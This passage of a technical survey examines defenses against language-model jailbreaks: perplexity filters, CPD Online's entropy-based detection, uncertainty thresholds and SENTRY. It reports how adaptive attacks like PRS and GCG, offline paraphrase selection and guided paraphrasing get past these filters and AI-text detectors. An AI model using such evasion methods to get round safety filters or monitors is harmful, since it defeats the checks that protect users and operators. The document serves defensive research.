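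Jain and colleagues were surprised by this, because in image recognition they would have expected the search to satisfy both terms quickly. An image has thousands of values to adjust, so when a change worsens one term, the search can compensate by adjusting other values. A suffix has only 20 tokens, and replacing one can easily improve one term while worsening the other. A longer suffix would give the search more freedom but also far more combinations to try, and the attacker can run only a limited number of trials. They concluded that the text optimizers available in 2023 were too weak to achieve low perplexity and a working jailbreak together, and said that this might or might not change rapidly. They expected that a much better optimizer would make the security of language models look more like that of image classifiers.

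The filters also blocked harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of normal instructions, the whole-prompt filter blocked 6 percent of prompts on average and the windowed filter blocked 9 percent, with a high of 16 percent for one model. Jain and colleagues considered losing about one benign prompt in ten untenable and suggested passing suspicious prompts to another defense instead of discarding them. They had set the thresholds using a list of harmful requests, without choosing a false-positive rate in advance. The resulting filters were unusually strict, which matters for any comparison with later work.

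### What a stronger attack achieved

The 2025 version of *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, by Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, reached a different conclusion about adaptive attacks. Its filter is the simple scorer described earlier, with a threshold that passes 99.9 percent of natural text. To build it, they counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. The counts give the probability of each token:

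$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

Here *C* is a count, and every pair gets one extra count so that a pair missing from the data does not have zero probability. Each eight-token window contains seven pairs, and the filter blocks the prompt if the perplexity of any window reaches 38,276.

Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a very strange one has 1 in a million. A window with three strange pairs and four ordinary ones has a perplexity of about 19,000 and passes the filter. With four strange pairs and three ordinary ones, the perplexity is about 52,000 and the filter blocks the prompt. An attacker can therefore use quite a lot of strange text, as long as it is spread out.

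Boreiko and colleagues chose this crude scorer for several reasons. It gives the same score whichever chatbot is under attack, and anyone can see which token pairs made a prompt look suspicious. It needs only a table lookup, so adaptive attacks take little enough compute to study properly. They also tried predicting from longer runs of tokens, but this made the filter worse. Most long runs are rare even in a trillion tokens, so natural text looks strange too.

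They tested five attacks on ten open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests. GCG and PRS search directly for effective strings, readable or not. PRS makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that help. The other three, AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST, were designed to produce more natural text. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
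|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The filter reduces the success rate of PRS, the strongest of the five original attacks, to zero and that of GCG to nearly zero. When attackers adapt to the filter, PRS succeeds 82 percent of the time, only 7 percentage points less than without the filter. The largest drop was on Llama 2 7B, from 82 to 63 percent. On Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the success rate fell from 97 to 96 percent.

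Jain and colleagues had added perplexity to the search objective as a weighted penalty. Boreiko and colleagues instead accepted a change only if the prompt would still pass the filter. This suits the attacker better, because lowering perplexity further once a prompt is under the threshold gains nothing. On Llama 2 7B, the adapted PRS strings' median perplexity under the pair-counting model fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold of 38,276. The strings still weren't fluent. Their median perplexity under Llama 2 itself was about 56,000, and a person would have seen at once that something was wrong.

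The researchers tried several ways of adapting each attack and reported the best. Their first versions for PRS were weaker than the one they settled on after talking to PRS's designers. If they had stopped earlier, they would have credited the filter with more protection than it gives, as Carlini and Wagner nearly did with the uncertainty-based image detector.

Part of the difference from 2023 comes from the strictness of the filters. One blocked about 9 percent of benign prompts and the other about 0.1 percent of natural text, which makes the second much easier to pass. Boreiko and colleagues also tested a stricter threshold, which blocked 5 percent of natural text, on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests. Getting PRS to succeed more than 25 percent of the time was difficult. A perplexity threshold can therefore weaken this attack, but they thought that blocking so much natural text might be unacceptable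 in practice. They also suspected that a better adaptive attack exists for the strict setting. Strings they optimized on Llama 2 under strict thresholds worked surprisingly often on other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the low success rate on Llama 2 understates what the strings could do elsewhere.

The lenient threshold also rejects far more requests in some languages than in others. The filter rejected 0.3 percent of the 300 requests in English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated them, it rejected 29 percent of the German versions, 38 percent of the French and 69 percent of the Finnish, but at most 1 percent of the Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

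### What the extra computation is worth

The filter also increased the computation attacks required. On Llama 2 7B with 50 requests, PRS succeeded 90 percent of the time without a filter and needed a median of 3.4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per attack. With the pair-counting filter, it succeeded 62 percent of the time and needed a median of 5.2 × 10¹⁶, about 1.5 times as many.

The high success rate shows that binding fails, since an attacker can change the score a great deal and keep most of the attack's effect. A company therefore cannot claim that the filter stops optimized jailbreaks. But the filter takes very little compute, blocks copied GCG and PRS strings almost completely, and makes new ones somewhat less effective and slower to find. These benefits are real, though much smaller than a test on the original attacks would suggest.

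The computation an attack requires also complicates the measurement, because failure under a fixed computing budget could mean either that the filter made success impossible or that the attacker ran out of computing time. Boreiko and colleagues examined this by replacing their pair-counting model with the chatbot's own perplexity, which Jain and colleagues had used. For Llama 2 7B, a windowed threshold of 5,000 passed 99.9 percent of natural text. The attacker had to run the chatbot to score each candidate, and the median computation rose to 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, nearly seven times the number without a filter. The success rate was again 62 percent. The same strings also got past a filter on the perplexity of the whole prompt.

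Boreiko and colleagues conclude that the score requiring more computation gives a false sense of security, because researchers with a limited budget may give up before they find the attacks. Jain and colleagues had argued that a defense is valuable in itself if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs. Either view can be right, depending on the attacker one assumes, but here the increase is small in absolute terms. An Nvidia A100, a data-center chip introduced in 2020, could perform 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations in about 13 minutes at its theoretical peak speed. Real programs run several times slower, but even a few hours would not deter someone who badly wants one particular answer.

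In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) set whole-prompt perplexity thresholds at the 90th percentile of benign prompts. These thresholds ranged from 245 to 536 depending on the model, while the optimized attack prompts had an average perplexity of only 44 to 105.

### Adding up small deviations

One reply is that these filters measure the wrong feature of the text. Perplexity is an average, so it ignores the order of predictable and unpredictable words. A prompt that alternates between the two can have the same perplexity as one that starts predictably and then stays slightly odd to the end. A request with an attack suffix should resemble the second prompt, because the text becomes less predictable where the suffix begins. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) presents CPD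 Online, a detector that looks for such a change.

CPD Online uses the entropy of the model's prediction at each token instead of perplexity. The two can differ because entropy, which measures how uncertain the prediction is, can be high even when the next word is plausible. According to Alshaalan and Rodrigues, optimized suffixes often keep entropy slightly raised over many tokens, even when the text is fluent.

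To decide what counts as raised, the detector uses the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before every user's message. It takes the median entropy over the system prompt, $\hat\mu_0$, and a measure of spread, $\hat\sigma_0$, which is 1.4826 times the median distance from that median. (The constant makes the result comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data.) It then converts the entropy at each token of the user's message into a number of spreads above or below the baseline:

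$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}$$

The rest is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for noticing when a steady process has shifted. It keeps a running total, known as a cumulative sum or CUSUM:

$$W_t = \max\{0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k\}, \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold *h*. $W_t$ grows while entropy is above the baseline and shrinks while it is below, but it never drops below zero, so a long passage of low entropy can't offset a later rise. The detector subtracts a constant *k* at every step to ignore slight increases. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set *k* to 0 in their main experiments.

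Suppose the system prompt has a median entropy of 2.0 and a spread of 0.5, *h* is 4, and a user sends a ten-token message whose last five tokens are an attack suffix.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| *Z* | −1.0 | 2.0 | −2.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
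| *W* | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

The highest entropy in the message, 3.0, is at the second token, in the harmless part. It raises the total to 2.0, but the next token brings it back to 0. No token in the suffix reaches 3.0, yet the total rises at every step and crosses the threshold at the ninth token. A threshold on single tokens could not have caught the suffix without also flagging the second token. The detector can also estimate where the suffix began by finding the last token at which the total was 0. That was the fifth, so it correctly places the start at the sixth.

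The allowance matters here. With *k* at 0.5, the total would reach only 3.1 by the tenth token, and there would be no alarm.

### CPD Online on prompts with matched perplexity

To test the detector, Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack programs, including GCG and several that try to keep the text fluent. For each of six open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, they picked 1,012 benign prompts whose perplexities had the same distribution as those of the fluent attacks. Half of the benign prompts came from a multilingual question dataset and half from an instruction dataset.

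Plain perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 on this benchmark, about chance, because the benign prompts were chosen to match the attacks in perplexity. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well perplexity would work on normal traffic. The matching was meant to test whether other scores can still detect attacks when plain perplexity can't.

They compared detectors mainly by the F1 score, which for precision *P* and recall *R* (another name for the true-positive rate) is

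$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

CPD Online had F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.85 across the six models, and windowed perplexity had scores of 0.74 to 0.83 with the best window size for each model. The gap was largest on Llama 2 7B, where the scores were 0.82 and 0.74, and the two detectors nearly tied on Vicuna 7B. The baseline for these results is 0.67, the F1 score of a filter that blocks everything when half the prompts are attacks (precision 0.5, recall 1).

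CPD Online was also better at finding the suffix. On Llama 2 7B, 80 percent of its alarms were inside an attack suffix, compared with 17 to 46 percent for windowed perplexity. The other 20 percent were on benign prompts. Together with the F1 score of 0.82, this implies that the detector caught roughly 85 percent of attacks and flagged roughly 22 percent of benign prompts. The false-positive rate would presumably be lower on everyday traffic, since these benign prompts were chosen to resemble attacks, but 22 percent is far above the 1 percent that Google's researchers already regarded as high.

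In a further experiment on Llama 2 7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues separated the effect of the detector's use of entropy from that of its running total. They compared entropy with the negative log-probability of each actual token, which is the quantity that perplexity averages. They tested each signal with both a running total and a simple threshold on the highest single-token value.

| F1 score | Negative log-probability | Entropy |
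|---|---|---|
| Highest single token | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Running total | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Switching to a running total added 12 to 14 points, while the choice of signal made a difference of at most 6. The values used to compute ordinary perplexity did better than entropy in both rows, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because it lets them take the baseline from the system prompt. The experiment supports the claim that sequence matters, but gives no reason to think entropy is a better sign of an attack than perplexity. A perplexity filter could gain most of the benefit by adding up deviations over the prompt.

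These results depend on having examples of the attacks. Thresholds are usually set using only benign data, but here the researchers chose *h* to maximize F1 on a training portion that included all five attack programs. They also ran a test that left one program out when setting the threshold and used that program for evaluation. CPD Online averaged 0.45 to 0.49 in this test, and windowed perplexity scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher. (The scores are low partly because each test had several times more benign prompts than attacks, which reduces precision.) CPD Online thus lost its advantage over windowed perplexity on an unfamiliar kind of attack, even though none of these attacks had been designed to evade it.

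Alshaalan and Rodrigues advise against using CPD Online alone. They suggest running it on every prompt and calling a slower safety classifier only when the score is high enough. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4 percent were attacks, this avoided up to 42 percent of the calls to one classifier, and the share of attacks caught fell only from 85 to 82 percent. But an attacker who can keep the score low gets past both, because the prompt never reaches the classifier.

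It is unknown whether an attacker can do that. The benchmark includes attacks optimized for low perplexity and some optimized to evade the safety classifier, but none optimized against CPD Online. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that adaptive attackers may try to design suffixes with smaller shifts in entropy. Such an attacker would aim to keep the running total below *h* and could check every candidate suffix by running the model. Boreiko and colleagues' attack on the chatbot's own perplexity worked in the same way and still succeeded 62 percent of the time. A limit on the running total may be harder to satisfy, because a suffix has to avoid many small deviations as well as a few large ones, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test how much harder.

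## Rewording a request until its score falls below the threshold

Most attacks on perplexity filters leave the forbidden request unchanged and attach other text to it. An attacker can also reword the request. This requires no gradients or token search, since any chatbot can paraphrase, and it can work against any score that depends on wording, including a model's stated confidence.

Let *x* be a request, *R*(*x*) the set of all texts that ask for the same thing, *s* a score that is higher for more suspicious text, and τ the threshold at which the system abstains. The threshold holds against rewording only if

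$$\min_{x' \in R(x)} s(x') \ge \tau$$

An attacker can reword a request until its score falls below the threshold, so the filter must block even the least suspicious wording of that request. Suppose a bookseller's chatbot must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel, and its filter blocks every prompt that scores 50 or more (the scores are invented).

| Wording | Score |
|---|---|
| Reveal the murderer's identity. | 120 |
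| Who is the killer in this book? | 85 |
| Which character turns out to have done it? | 62 |
| I read this years ago and forgot how it ends. Who was it? | 31 |

The filter blocks three of the four wordings, so its true-positive rate on this list is 75 percent. But the fourth wording has the minimum score, 31, and a reader who finds it gets the answer. The bookseller could lower the threshold to 31, but the filter would then also block every ordinary question that scores between 31 and 50, and a fifth wording might score 25. A sentence with ten places where any of three words would do has 59,049 versions with the same structure. A program could score all of those, but there is no limit to the ways people can restructure or lengthen the request. Any test therefore covers only a sample of the wordings, and the true minimum may be lower than the lowest score in that sample.

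### Selecting a paraphrase offline

If the scoring model is public, the attacker can score candidate wordings privately and send only one that passes. The operator sees a single unremarkable prompt, so a limit on failed attempts doesn't help. If each paraphrase passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* passes is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 0.2, ten paraphrases give a chance of 0.89. With *p* at only 0.02, ten give 0.18 and a hundred give 0.87.

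Paraphrases of one request often don't pass or fail independently, because they share its subject and usually the patterns of one paraphrasing program. Suppose half of all requests have paraphrases that each pass with probability 0.4, and the other half have none that pass. The average pass probability is still 0.2, but an attacker who tries ten paraphrases gets at least one through only about half the time, and trying more barely helps.

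An experiment by Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, lets us check the formula. They paraphrased machine-written passages to get them past an OpenAI detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The detector caught all the originals and about 92 percent of the passages after one paraphrase. With independent paraphrases, the best of ten would have passed 57 percent of the time, but it passed only 20 percent of the time. (The paper's introduction implies 40 percent, which is also well short of 57.)

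An attacker who can't get the real scoring model can use a stand-in. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase machine-written text, using a public detector to select the most human-looking continuation at every token. This allows far more choice than picking among ten finished texts. They tested the results on eight detectors at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Plain paraphrasing lowered the true-positive rate by an average of 30 percent relative to its starting value, and guided paraphrasing lowered it by 88 percent. Excluding the detector used for guidance, the average reduction from guided paraphrasing was still about 86 percent. MAGE, a detector not used for guidance, caught 77 percent of the texts before guided paraphrasing and 14 percent after.

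Cheng and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers because good detectors learn roughly the same picture of human writing. If that's right, an operator gains little by keeping the scoring model secret, as long as the attacker can find another model trained for the same task.

### Detectors of machine-written text

The best measurements of rewording come from the related problem of telling a language model's writing from a person's. Many of the detectors use likelihood, as perplexity filters do, and researchers commonly compare them at a fixed false-positive rate. Unlike perplexity filters, which flag high perplexity, these detectors treat low perplexity as suspicious because language models tend to write predictable text.

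*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays as machine-written. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, and the rate fell to 11.6 percent. The essays now contained a machine's wording, but the richer vocabulary had raised their perplexity, which made them look more human.

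The same year, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, a paraphraser that can rewrite whole paragraphs and reorder their content. It was tested against detectors including DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a passage and measures how far its probability drops. The drop tends to be larger for model-written text. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, DetectGPT caught 70.3 percent of passages by GPT-2 XL, but only 4.6 percent after DIPPER paraphrased them at its strongest setting. By an automatic measure, 94 percent of the paraphrases kept the meaning. Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each passage only once, but pointed out that an attacker with access to the detector could sample several paraphrases and keep one that passed.

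One proposed defense is for the company that runs the model to store everything it generates. A new text counts as machine-written if its similarity score with any stored text is high enough. A paraphrase keeps most of the names and content of the original, so rewording lowers this score much less easily than it lowers likelihood. With 15 million stored texts and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the method caught 97 percent of paraphrased book passages and 80 percent of paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It caught fewer than 25 percent when it had only 20 words to match.

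Sadasivan and colleagues weakened this defense too, lowering its detection rate to about 60 percent after five rounds of rewording with DIPPER. Human raters judged that 70 percent of such repeated paraphrases preserved the content well, so the rewording sometimes lost meaning.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (October 2026) tested nine detectors on text from 11 language models. One round of paraphrasing with DIPPER raised the AUROC of five detectors. For Binoculars, which compares a text's perplexity under two models, it rose from 0.854 to 0.935. Yet at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of human texts, all nine detectors caught fewer machine texts, and the share Binoculars caught fell from 74 to 68 percent. AUROC can rise while detection falls because AUROC compares the scores of every pair of human and machine texts,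 while a strict threshold depends only on the highest scores. DIPPER left its own traces and made the machine texts' scores more alike, so the low scores rose while some of the high ones dropped below the threshold.

Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms reduced detection much more and kept the meaning better. Binoculars then caught 30 percent of the texts. Detection fell far less for two trained classifiers, which rely more on style than on probabilities, but each had caught less than a quarter of the texts before the substitutions. The effect also depends on the kind of rewriting. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small model made text easier to detect, while a second, heavier round cut one detector's detection rate from 99.5 to 67.5 percent.

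Commercial detectors are harder to evade. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram, two products that schools use. Simple paraphrasing did little to evade them. The researchers had more success with a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They trained it lightly to turn machine paraphrases back into the human originals, then ran each text through it up to ten times. Over the rounds, both products rated the text as increasingly human, but its meaning drifted.

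One example is a news story about a police force, which both products at first gave a zero percent chance of being written by a human. After ten rounds of rewording, both gave it 100 percent, and a language model judge rated it 9 out of 10 for preserving the original meaning. But the rewording had changed the date of an earlier scandal from 2016 to November 2018. Automatic scores for meaning can miss changes like this, so success rates that rely on them are probably somewhat too high.

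### A ceiling on every detector

Better scoring methods might raise the lowest score that paraphrasing can reach, but the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions of text limits what any score can do. If 50 percent of machine texts and 30 percent of human texts have some feature, the difference is 0.2. TV is the largest such difference over all possible features, including complicated combinations of them. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

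"The detector flags this text" is itself a feature, so the true-positive rate can't exceed the false-positive rate by more than TV:

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{TV}$$

Sadasivan and colleagues turned this into a bound on AUROC. On a plot of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, the curve must stay under a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The space above that line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area from the unit square gives

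$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1-\frac{(1-\mathrm{TV})^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.68. The first inequality is more useful for a fixed threshold. With the same TV and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, no detector can catch more than 21 percent of machine texts. Catching 90 percent at that false-positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

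The theorem also applies to paraphrases if the two distributions are machine and human rewordings of the same text. A paraphraser that writes more like a person lowers the upper bound on every detector's performance. Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance to shrink as language models improve. Their evidence is a toy dataset and estimates for the GPT-2 family, and they acknowledge that the true distance between real distributions is extremely hard to measure.

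The first inequality also gives a lower bound on TV, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. On Shill and Nandi's texts, Binoculars had a true-positive rate of 74 percent at a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, so TV was at least about 0.73. After a DIPPER paraphrase it was still at least 0.67, so paraphrasing had not made machine text indistinguishable from human text in that test. After synonym substitution, the true-positive rate was 30 percent, which gives a lower bound of only 0.29. The actual distance may have been larger, because a better detector might have caught more.

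Krishna and colleagues object that the theorem does not cover their retrieval defense. They are right in the sense that the ceiling applies to detectors that use only the text, while their detector also uses a store of past outputs.

### More text raises the ceiling

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a small total variation distance (TV) makes detection slow but not impossible. For example, if one coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, the TV for a single toss is 0.2, and the best guess about which coin was tossed is right 60 percent of the time. If the same coin is tossed repeatedly, guessing by the majority result is right about 85 percent of the time after 25 tosses and about 98 percent after 100.

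The same holds for independent samples of text. As their number *n* grows, the TV between *n* human samples and *n* machine samples approaches 1. To reach an AUROC of *A*, the best detector needs a number of samples on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{TV}^2}\log\frac{1}{1-A}$$

Halving the distance quadruples the number of samples needed. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, AUROC rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15 percent, but longer passages were still easier to detect.

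Sadasivan and colleagues answered that sentences in one document are correlated, so they carry less information than independent samples. They added that a teacher can't ask a student for several more essays. The reply they were answering does include a version for correlated samples, which requires more of them. As Schnell notes, the two results don't contradict each other. One concerns how close the distributions are, and the other concerns how much evidence the detector has.

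The pessimistic side fits a single short prompt much better. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, notes that with only one sample, the reply offers no useful guarantee when TV is small. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested detectors with a separate threshold for each text length, set at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. With 10 tokens, three detectors caught between 3 and 11 percent of machine text, about as well as flagging 5 percent of texts at random. With 200 tokens, they caught between 36 and 59 percent. By Janga and Zhan's formula, the detector based on likelihood alone would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80 percent.

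One recommendation is that a detector give no verdict when a text is too short. A chatbot filter can't do this, because it must either let a short prompt through or refuse it. The attacker also chooses how long the prompt is. An operator could pool many prompts from the same user, but the threshold would then no longer apply to a single request.

Garland points out that people write differently from one another, which limits even the best detector. Suppose one student's writing is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of a model's output, and the university insists that no student face a false-positive rate above 1 percent. The detector can then catch at most 6 percent of machine-written essays. A public chatbot's users are at least as varied as a university's students, so capping the false-positive rate for every user would similarly limit how many adversarial requests the defense could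 catch.

### Hiding an author and hiding a request

A reworded harmful request must keep its meaning, or the model will answer a different question. The prompt therefore contains enough for the target model to work out what the user wants, and a filter that understands text equally well could in principle work it out too. Measured over whole texts, the total variation distance (TV) between harmful and harmless requests should stay large, except for questions that people ask for both good and bad reasons. Detecting machine-written text is different because a text need not contain any trace of who wrote it, so if a model wrote exactly as people do, even a perfect reader could not tell the difference.

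Perplexity discards most of this information. Once a filter has reduced a prompt to one number, the ceiling depends on the total variation distance between the distributions of that number, which can be smaller than the distance between the distributions of the full texts but never larger. A plainly worded request for help with a crime may have the same perplexity as a request for a recipe, and no perplexity threshold can then separate them. Jain and colleagues' filters passed every AdvBench request in its original wording, so an attacker would not have needed to reword any of them to get below the threshold.

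The attacker still has to get past the model's own refusals. Suppose 90 percent of paraphrases pass the filter, 80 percent of those keep the meaning, and the model answers 5 percent of the paraphrases that do both. The attacker can check the first two conditions in private by scoring and reading the paraphrases. To learn whether a company's model will answer, the attacker usually has to send it a real request, and at 5 percent would need about 20 requests on average, again assuming independence. The operator can see those requests, but the attacker also learns something from each refusal.

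Changes in meaning also matter differently for jailbreaks than in authorship studies. A student's essay with one wrong date is still an essay, but a technical question with one wrong quantity may get a useless answer. But an attacker can ask any question whose answer supplies the forbidden information. The percentages from authorship studies therefore can't serve as estimates for jailbreaks. A comparable test of an abstention filter would count a paraphrase as a success only if it passed the filter and the model then gave the forbidden information.

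## Thresholds on the model's uncertainty and stated confidence

Some defenses measure how uncertain the model is about its answer and ignore the prompt's wording, because the model still has to answer the prompt however an attacker words it. The system abstains if the model spreads its probability over many continuations, gives conflicting answers when sampled several times, or states low confidence.

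People hope that withholding uncertain answers will leave a more accurate set, which it should if wrong answers tend to be uncertain. They also hope the same rule will stop attacks, if jailbreaks make a model uncertain. In both cases, an attacker may be able to change the model's uncertainty.

### Abstaining on honest mistakes

In their 2024 experiments on Llama 2, Tomani and colleagues found that the best measure of uncertainty depends on the kind of failure. For models trained with human feedback, semantic entropy was usually best at ranking wrong answers below right ones, with an average AUROC of 0.69. Counting hedge words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" was almost useless for this, at 0.53, yet it detected about half of the unanswerable questions. On grade-school math problems, every measure was close to chance.

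Llama 2 is long out of date, but the basic method has held up. The main alternative is abstention training, which teaches the model when to say it doesn't know. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that the usual scores can't compare the two fairly. Suppose one model answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while another answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05 percent of all questions, compared with 8 percent for the second, but right answers to only about 5 percent, compared with 72 percent. Neither rate shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain.

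Zhang and colleagues therefore fix the share of questions answered, *c*, and compare the error rate *r* among the answers given. They split that error rate into parts:

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the error rate before any training or abstention. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong.

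Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 300 answers, 240 of them wrong. That leaves 160 errors among 700 answers, or 23 percent. If training also corrects 35 of the remaining errors, the rate falls to 18 percent, although the system is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

TruthRL, a leading form of abstention training, had a lower error rate than a simple threshold on semantic entropy because it answered better. The two were about equally good at choosing which answers to withhold. On average across nine combinations of model and dataset, 84.3 percent of the answers TruthRL withheld had originally been wrong, compared with 84.6 percent for the threshold.

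The researchers then trained models only to answer correctly and put a threshold on a separate estimate of confidence. When all methods answered the same share of questions, this one's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention training methods. The advantage over TruthRL is modest, since the new method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. But the operator can adjust the new method's threshold at any time, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards barely changed how often it answered.

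A fixed confidence threshold remains one of the best ways to avoid honest mistakes, but it needs maintenance. Training for accuracy often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so the researchers refitted their estimator to the trained model.

### Do jailbreaks make a model uncertain?

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, explain why a model's uncertainty might reveal a jailbreak. A safety-trained model is confident both when it refuses a plainly harmful request and when it answers an ordinary one. A successful jailbreak gets the model to write something that had little precedent in its training, so its next-token probabilities should be more spread out.

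Their detector, SENTRY, lets the model write ten tokens of its reply. If these contain a standard refusal phrase, SENTRY counts the attack as failed. Otherwise it computes a weighted score for the reply *x* to a prompt *q*:

$$S = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl[-\ln P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, q)\bigr]$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on how much the meaning of the sentence changes when token *i* is removed, and the weights add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 0.54. Without the weights, the average would be 0.34. The weighting raises the score here because the model was least sure of the most important word. (Rubenbauer and colleagues call this an entropy, but like perplexity it uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote.)

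They tested 50 benign prompts, 50 plainly harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks on each of eight open models. The table gives the average score for the middle half of each group on four of the models.

| Model | Benign | Plainly harmful | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

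On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY caught every successful jailbreak. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, caught half, but like SENTRY it was given only ten tokens, and it normally needs much more text. On Vicuna, jailbreaks scored slightly lower than benign prompts, and SENTRY's true-positive rate was 33 percent. Rubenbauer and colleagues expected this because Vicuna has had little safety training and answers most harmful requests without a jailbreak. The method therefore works best on models that already refuse well.

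SENTRY sets its threshold at the 75th percentile of benign scores, so it flags a quarter of benign prompts by design. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, that is about 250 false alarms for each attack caught. The threshold also depends heavily on which benign prompts the engineer uses. For Llama 3 8B, the 75th percentile was 0.21 on the original 50 prompts but 0.34 on a larger set of 2,000. A threshold of 0.21 would probably have flagged more than half of the larger set, but one of 0.34 would have missed at least a quarter of the jailbreaks. Rubenbauer and colleagues conclude that 50 prompts generalize fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

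The 50 jailbreaks for a given model also varied little. All used the same long template, which combined several known tricks, and only the harmful request at the end changed. On a small version of DeepSeek R1, the lower and upper quartiles of the jailbreak scores were both 0.81, presumably because the model began nearly every reply with the same words. The experiment shows that certain templates raise the score, but most of the evidence comes from a single template.

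Rubenbauer and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers will not optimize against the score. There is good reason to doubt that it would work if they did. GCG searches for text that makes the model very likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase. If that phrase fills the first ten tokens, a successful search pushes their probabilities toward 1 and SENTRY's score toward 0, so the attacker would not need to add a detector term to the usual objective. Nobody has reported running this obvious test on SENTRY.

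### Entropy inside the model

CPD Online adds up small rises in entropy across a prompt. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) also tracks entropy across a prompt, but measures it partway through the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces a prediction. The paper uses the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to the state of an earlier layer, and computes the entropy of the resulting prediction at every token of the prompt.

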